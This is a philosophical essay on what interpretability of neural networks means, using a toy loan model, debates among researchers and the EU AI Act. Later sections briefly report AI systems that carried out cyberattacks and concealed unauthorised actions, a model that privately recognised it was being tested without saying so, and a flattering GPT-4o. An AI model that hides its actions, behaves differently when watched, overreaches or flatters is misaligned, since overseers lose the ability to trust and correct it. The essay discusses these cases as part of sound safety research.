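The loan network computes h = max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) and outputs 1 if h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For the applicant with a high income and a missed payment, the deductive explanation is that x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are both 1, so h is 0, so the output is 0. We can interpret this explanation in several ways.

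A partial interpretation keeps the fact we want to explain and changes how we explain it. For example, we could derive the same output from the shorter premise that the output is 0 whenever x<sub>2</sub> is 1. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including how the fact is described. For example, we could replace x<sub>2</sub> with "missed payment" and the output 0 with "reject" throughout.

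An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only some of the cases the old one covered, and otherwise global. For example, for applicants with a high income, the network's formula reduces to h = 1 − x<sub>2</sub>, and the bend disappears. Erasmus and colleagues give the similar example of a network that has learned to output absolute values. For positive inputs, it returns the input unchanged.

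An isomorphic interpretation replaces the model with an equivalent one, such as the loan tree. An approximative interpretation uses a model that is only similar, such as the rule "approve anyone with a high income". Popular methods such as LIME are both local and approximative because they fit a simple model to a network's outputs near one input.

Converting a model into an equivalent one doesn't always make it easier to understand. A lender might check thirty favourable signs and approve anyone with at least fifteen. A neural network can apply this rule with one node, but the smallest decision tree that makes the same decisions has 300,540,195 endpoints. Erasmus and colleagues note that trees converted from useful networks tend to be very large.

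The definition given by Erasmus and colleagues makes interpretability too easy to achieve. If an engineer relabels one input of a deep network from V17 to "income", the explanation of its outputs becomes slightly easier to understand, so the network would count as interpretable. We could avoid this by requiring the new explanation to be understandable enough for a given audience, but we would then need an account of what makes explanations understandable, which Erasmus and colleagues deliberately leave to others.

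### Do networks really have explanations already?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced it.

Páez objects to each of the four accounts. Laws have to be general, but a list of weights describes a single artefact. The statistical account explains why the network is usually right, not why it gave this rating. If we already know that a cat detector is reliable, we learn nothing from hearing that it will probably recognise a cat. The two causal accounts require physical processes, whereas nodes exchange numbers. The computer's circuits are physical, but he sees no way to match their activity to the network's calculations.

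He also argues that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate predictions. This confuses whether the training data determine the weights with whether anyone can inspect them. The result he cites concerns the first question. The data often don't determine the weights, as in the loan model with a duplicated column, but the lender can still open the file and read the weights.

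Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input. They add that a record of every step in that computation amounts to a formal proof that the input gives that output. Only the owner of a secret network can produce such a record for it.

Páez's objection about laws is stronger, though little depends on it. The record exists whether or not we call it a scientific explanation, and for a large network it is far too long for anyone to follow. Both sides agree that people lack understanding. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI", where people show they understand a system by using it successfully.

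### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin thinks interpretability has to be built into the model. She says designers usually restrict an interpretable model's form to make it useful to someone or to fit what they know about the subject. They might allow only a few inputs, or require a risk score to rise with each risk factor. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is automatically faithful. She thinks interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition because the right restrictions depend on the subject.

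She contrasts this with training a second, simpler model to explain a black box. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If the second model matched the first perfectly, we wouldn't need the first. If it agrees with the first only 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when.

The errors may also affect the people who most need an explanation. Suppose the lender explains its network with the rule "approve anyone with a high income", and 4% of applicants have a high income and a missed payment. The rule agrees with the network 96% of the time, but it is wrong about every high-income applicant whom the lender rejects. Those applicants would conclude that the lender had made a mistake.

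A second model that gives the same outputs as the first may use different inputs. In its study of the COMPAS risk score, ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She reports that a much simpler model predicts arrests within two years as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

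Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's answer. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither can explain why the network chose one answer over the other.

These are good reasons to distrust many explanations of black boxes, but "must be wrong" is too strong. An explanation can be true without covering the whole model. "A missed payment guarantees rejection" is true of the loan network, but it couldn't replace the network because it doesn't determine what happens to applicants without a missed payment. Rudin's argument works against a second model presented as a complete account of the first.

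If someone converts the loan network into the loan tree, Erasmus and colleagues would say they have interpreted the network, while Rudin would say they have found an interpretable model and should use it instead. Rudin's advice is good when such a tree exists, and she argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. But nobody has a readable replacement for a large language model, so its users can only choose among partial and approximate explanations.

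### When is an approximation good enough?

Páez defends simple copies of black boxes as "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in detail, and he thinks people can learn about a network from a simple copy in the same way.

His evidence is mixed. In one experiment he cites, rule-based explanations helped people identify which factor had decided a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. His main example of a simple copy is the list of rules for predicting strokes, but Rudin and other researchers derived that list from patient records, not from another model. It is the kind of model she recommends.

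Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, offers a narrower defence, limited to scientific uses. Human experts often make good judgements but give reasons that don't match what they paid attention to. We still rely on them because of their track record. Oh argues that scientists can likewise rely on an approximate explanation if they state its limits and test what it suggests. He excludes methods that do no better than random guessing. According to a study he cites, these include many popular methods.

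An approximate explanation of a diagnostic network may suggest that a certain protein matters. Researchers can then test the protein's role in the disease in the laboratory. If they confirm it, they have learned something about the disease, even if the network was relying on something else.

This defence doesn't help the rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model, not about the world. The comparison with experts shows only that we can sometimes trust a judgement without having its real reasons, not that invented reasons explain it. The lender would do better to run the network again without the missed payment. If the decision changes, the lender has a true answer about the model and no longer needs the approximation.

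### Are there explanations inside the network?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's internal computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The analysis of the clock-addition network is an example. The paper classes mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc because researchers apply it to a network after training.

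Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a third option, alongside models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc explanations. In their view, it aims to uncover explanations that are already in the network, whereas a post-hoc explanation may be a story that happens to fit the outputs. They set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
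|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the larger system around it | A chatbot gave the right date because its software searched the web |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | A pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces how causes produced the result, without gaps | A metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated |
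| Falsifiable | Some evidence could show it to be wrong | Something in the network favoured this applicant |

The middle two examples come from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The rod example fails because it cites a general law. To pass, it would have to describe how heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

A complete record of a network's arithmetic seems to meet all four conditions, and every network has one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record trivial and want a more compact explanation, expressed in concepts the network learned. Their conditions therefore help us judge which explanations are mechanistic, but not which models are interpretable.

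Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their argument that networks contain better explanations on the fact that many networks do well on new inputs. A network can do this only by using regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a description much shorter than a list of cases. They call the ideal description of this learned structure the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's internal values, layer by layer. Both "add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary" and the account that uses angles match the clock network's outputs, but only the account that uses angles also matches its steps.

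They adapt an argument about science to show that researchers can find ur-explanations. Some philosophers say that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation predicted what happens at each layer of a network but the network worked in some other way. They also hold that each ur-explanation is unique. Whether people could understand an ur-explanation is a separate question, and here they only conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in such networks.

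### Can incompatible explanations fit equally well?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate a network's activity into features, and the number of features they find depends on the tool's settings. Many take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where one scientist treats the firing of a neuron as a single event and another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both descriptions can be right, and which is more useful depends on what the scientist wants to know.

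This is compatible with much of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view. Descriptions at different levels can all be true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the audience's concepts and goals. Contradictory explanations of the same behaviour at the same level would be a bigger problem.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations of the same network, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if the two share a goal and a way of simplifying but differ about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs. One of the networks had six hidden nodes and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

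In one network, many circuits, meaning subsets of the network's nodes and connections, computed XOR perfectly without the rest. The nodes of a single circuit also had several consistent interpretations.

A simpler, hand-built network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its first node computes the total of its inputs, its second computes max(0, total − 1), and its output is the first node minus twice the second. We read an output above 0.5 as 1.

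| Inputs | First node | Second node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the first node detects whether at least one input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output combines the two. On another, the first node gives the answer, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no, and the second node adds nothing. Both readings fit every number in the table, so matching the network's internal values doesn't show which is right.

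Here we can decide between the two readings by giving the network the inputs 1 and 0 but forcing the first node to 2. On the first reading, the answer should be yes, because at least one input still seems to be 1 and the second node hasn't detected both. On the second reading, it should be no. The output is 2, which means yes, so only the first reading passes the test.

But experiments like this don't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms on their XOR network by changing its internal values, and both passed perfectly. Each algorithm also fitted more than one part of the network. This weakens the argument that an explanation's success would be a miracle unless it were right, because we can't tell which of two incompatible explanations is right when both succeed equally.

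The problem extends beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures performed identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Rival explanations or spare parts?

Some of these alternatives may be redundant parts of the same network rather than rival explanations of it. Suppose the loan network has two copies of its node and approves if their sum exceeds 0.5. Either copy alone would give the right decision for every applicant, so there are two perfect circuits with no hidden node in common. But a single account is still correct, namely that the network has two copies and needs only one.

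Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar result in three small language models answering questions that needed two steps, such as working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba and then naming Scar as the answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 nodes and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, over the correct one. Replacing 12 random nodes never had this effect.

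Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no node in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence was lower, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. The two subsets' effects are compatible, but they are evidence against calling either subset *the* cause of the answer.

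Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a node can affect an answer without holding the information it seems to hold. Setting 12 nodes to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on the nodes being active, but they didn't seem to carry anything specific to the question, such as facts about the capital.

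Méloux and colleagues also found that two different algorithms passed the same tests on one network, which redundant components can't explain. They suggest that researchers could adopt stricter tests or accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

The second option fits the clear cases better. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network with six hidden nodes and test what each one does. If interpretability required a single correct explanation, this network would count as opaque, even though people understand it far better than they understand any language model.

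## Do we need a definition, or only the purposes it serves?

If we accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a network, we judge explanations by their use. Krishnan judges interpretability the same way. She argues that the word is imprecise, and that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as ensuring that decisions are justified or that a lender doesn't discriminate. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, so someone who calls the problem a lack of interpretability is "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". She recommends that people discuss the end instead, where possible, and consider every means of reaching it.

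### Does a discrimination audit settle the matter?

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its opaque network discriminates against either of two groups, A and B. The auditors never look at the weights. They take last year's decisions on 1,000 applicants from each group and count the approvals:

| | Group A applicants | Approved | Group B applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 800 | 560 (70%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
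| Missed payment | 200 | 40 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

Group B's overall approval rate is 15 percentage points lower, but applicants with the same payment record were approved at the same rate in both groups. The auditors learned this without interpreting the network, as Krishnan would expect. These figures suggest the lender succeeded if it aimed to treat people with the same record equally, but it failed if it aimed for equal approval rates. The lender would still have to choose between these aims even if it had a perfect explanation of the network's weights.

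It also wouldn't explain why people in group B miss more payments. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that in some morally important areas, people may need explanations that refer to social structures as well as to the model. In this example, group B might miss more payments because lenders have charged its members higher interest, and neither the network nor the table contains that information.

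However, auditors find only the disparities they look for. Suppose another network approves 70% of men and 30% of women in group A, and 30% of men and 70% of women in group B, and all four subgroups are the same size. The approval rate is then 50% for each group, and also for men and women overall. The auditors will notice the difference only if they check combinations of group and sex. Someone who understood the network might know to check them. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, similarly warns that when people can't find out why an AI system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged.

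An audit also does little for one rejected applicant. Zerilli points out in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people who want to challenge a decision need to know how the system arrived at it. An applicant can't appeal on the ground that 45% of their group got loans. Rerunning the network without the missed payment would help them more because it would make the decision easier to understand, so it looks like a small piece of interpretation rather than an alternative to it.

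So Krishnan is right that some ends don't require interpretability, but that doesn't mean we can do without a definition of it. People want good eyesight mostly for things like reading, which a blind person can do with a screen reader, but optometrists still need to know what good eyesight is. Similarly, a lender choosing between an audit and a more interpretable model has to know which models are more interpretable.

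### One tool among others

Casper (2023), who works on interpretability himself, argues in *EIS II* that "interpretability" is not a term of fundamental importance to an engineer, and quotes Krishnan in support. He makes his case with a parable about a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image classifier often labelled black people as gorillas.

Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix the classifier. Alice finds the nodes and weights that seem responsible and publishes five types of evidence for her account. When a third researcher edits the model as her account suggests, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data includes very few black people. He suggests making the data more representative and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem.

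Because Casper invented the story, it doesn't show how often the simple solution works better. One commenter pointed out that Google's real solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything as a gorilla. Whether that solution succeeds depends on how we state the goal. It prevents the offensive label, but it doesn't make the system recognise black people as reliably as everyone else.

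Casper treats an analysis of a network's circuits as interchangeable with a test score, an input that makes the model fail, or the discovery of a bias in the training data. He once planned to define an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but he stopped caring about any particular definition. That definition would have been too broad. An engineer who finds that a deep network handles 85% of cases correctly has learned something new about it, but the network is as opaque as before. Casper could reply that the engineer shouldn't mind as long as the measurement helps, which may be good engineering advice but doesn't tell us what interpretability is.

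Some AI alignment researchers also focus on goals, but for them an interpretability method has to enable people to achieve those goals, such as predicting a model's behaviour, confirming that it has some property, or finding its faults. A better optimisation method isn't an interpretability method, because it can improve a model without anyone learning anything about it. A tool that shows engineers which training examples caused a model's errors does count, because the engineers use what they learn to improve the model. Software that proves something about a network is a borderline case, because most of the process is automated but a person has to decide what to prove.

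Adding a person excludes the optimisation method but not the discrimination audit, because people read the audit's results and act on them. To exclude the audit, we would have to specify what people must understand about the model, and then we would need a definition again.

### Research that leads to action

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want to judge interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They count research as interpretability work if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model, and call it actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. By an action they mean a decision that people wouldn't have made otherwise. Barbiero and colleagues used "actionable" differently, for definitions that yield rules for building models.

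Orgad and colleagues describe actionability using two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that it works. "This could inform safety research" is low on both. "Remove the typing-speed input from the loan network" is concrete, but it isn't validated until someone removes the input and checks the results. In one project that does well on both scales, researchers identified which demonstrations were harming a robot's training, left them out, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

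Orgad and colleagues also object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want researchers to compare these methods with ordinary alternatives, such as writing a better prompt or training the model further. Many methods may do badly in such a comparison. In one benchmark they cite, such alternatives often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

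These are sensible standards for research, but they can't replace a definition of interpretability. They apply only to work that explains or analyses a model, so using them requires us to recognise such work already. They also rate research rather than models. A study of the loan tree might lead to no new decisions because everyone already understands the tree. That would make the study less actionable without making the tree less interpretable.

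### Two companies change direction

Some of the largest interpretability teams now choose projects by expected use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

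One reason to study a model's internals is that people may be less able to catch problems by reading its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and which features of the situation influenced it.

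*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool suited to such questions. It works on activations, the values a network computes while processing an input. One copy of a language model turns the activations into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs them from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

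Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly and measuring its progress empirically.

These teams have changed what they work on, but that doesn't commit them to a new definition of interpretability. A team could believe that interpretability means complete understanding and still decide that partial understanding is a better use of its time. Lindsey's team also still does basic science on how models think and generalise. He writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to obtain. That claim makes sense only if we have some idea of what a complete account would be.

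### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislators have also done without a definition of interpretability. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a lender that buys credit-scoring software.

Article 86 lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

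The Act's list of definitions doesn't include interpretability, transparency or explanation. But the two articles specify who needs to understand something and roughly what, which many of the academic definitions don't. Neither article requires anyone to understand a network's weights. Orgad and colleagues say the Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, but a lender might be able to comply while its network remains opaque, for example by telling an applicant that the network's score decided the matter and that the missed payment was the main factor.

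The articles don't specify how transparent is "sufficiently" transparent, or what makes an explanation "meaningful". Official European standards, called harmonised standards, could supply some of this detail, and the Act presumes that systems that follow them comply with the corresponding requirements. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

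A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of this delay. These rules, which include Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so it may have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

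More time won't help if the available methods can't produce the right kind of explanation. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current methods often can't help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support moral and legal judgments such as blame. A lender could therefore send a rejected applicant a clear explanation that has little to do with how its network produced the decision.

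### When a false explanation serves the purpose

Suppose the lender wants fewer complaints, so it tells every rejected applicant that the problem was a missed payment, and complaints fall by half. They would have fallen just as much if the network had ignored missed payments, as long as applicants believed the lender. If a model were interpretable whenever its explanations served their purpose, a false explanation that applicants believed would make the network interpretable.

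We could respond that reducing complaints is the wrong purpose. A false explanation wouldn't serve the purposes Krishnan gives as examples, since it can't justify a decision or prevent discrimination. It also wouldn't help applicants who wanted to know how to get a loan next time, because they could clear their payment record and still be rejected. Orgad and colleagues have a similar safeguard, since an action based on a false explanation will often fail when tested. But these responses work because the purposes involved require people to have true beliefs about the model. To exclude the lie whatever the purpose, we have to require explanations to be faithful.

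The tool that describes activations in words raises the same issue, because its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. An unfaithful description might still give an auditor a useful lead, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe. Lindsey reports that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

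Even a well-chosen purpose can be hard to measure. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to the Google DeepMind post, supports the team's new direction but warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a substitute for a goal tends to drift away from that goal when researchers optimise it. A lender that judged how fairly it treated applicants by the number of complaints would have this problem.

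### Purposes that nobody has thought of

We can't always list the purposes in advance. Before researchers found the misleading effect of asthma in the pneumonia model, they might not have thought to write down "must not give patients with asthma a lower priority" as a goal. Interpretability is useful because it can reveal faults that nobody was testing for. This is a better reply to Krishnan than saying that interpretability serves the ends she lists well.

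Research has a similar problem. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before they had them. Orgad and colleagues give a smaller example, a study proposing that parts of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored values. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways of editing models.

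Such examples are easy to find afterwards, because people forget the theories that never became useful. These examples show that a funder shouldn't reject all research without a stated use, but they don't show how much of it to support. Orgad and colleagues don't want every study to be immediately actionable, so they disagree with the defenders of curiosity mainly about emphasis.

### Potts's answers to the sceptics

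In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts defends interpretability research against several objections, including the claim that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. He replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and because they are closed, deterministic systems. The comparison is encouraging, but people design a network's layers and its training, not the trained weights, which are the part that is hard to understand.

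He has a better answer to the claim that engineers need results, not understanding. He points out that structural engineers rely on models of wind shear, and epidemiologists rely on genetics. He also argues that interpretability research has produced improvements. For example, researchers discovered a mechanism inside language models called induction heads, which helped others design better models of a different type.

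But Potts also counts informal studies of how networks learn and behave as interpretability work, and concludes that there is very little room to deny that interpretability helps. This meaning is so broad that almost any progress in AI would support his conclusion, and it's hard to see what would count against it. Casper uses the word about as broadly to argue that it doesn't matter.

Potts concedes the most on safety, where in August 2025 he still could cite no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to find a circuit. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests for now, but also invest in interpretability for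 when those tests started to fail.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 may be an early example. A model that detects that it is being tested might behave differently outside the test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety. Finding such cases is closer to the success story that Potts was missing, although a warning sign does not by itself prevent harm.

Potts also values interpretability research for what it contributes to linguistics and cognitive science, and he likes that practical applications often give way to the thrill of discovery. Nobody needed a neural network to do clock addition, but people still wanted to know how it worked. If they wanted this for its own sake, then understanding the model was the end, and Krishnan's advice to state the end leads back to the original question.
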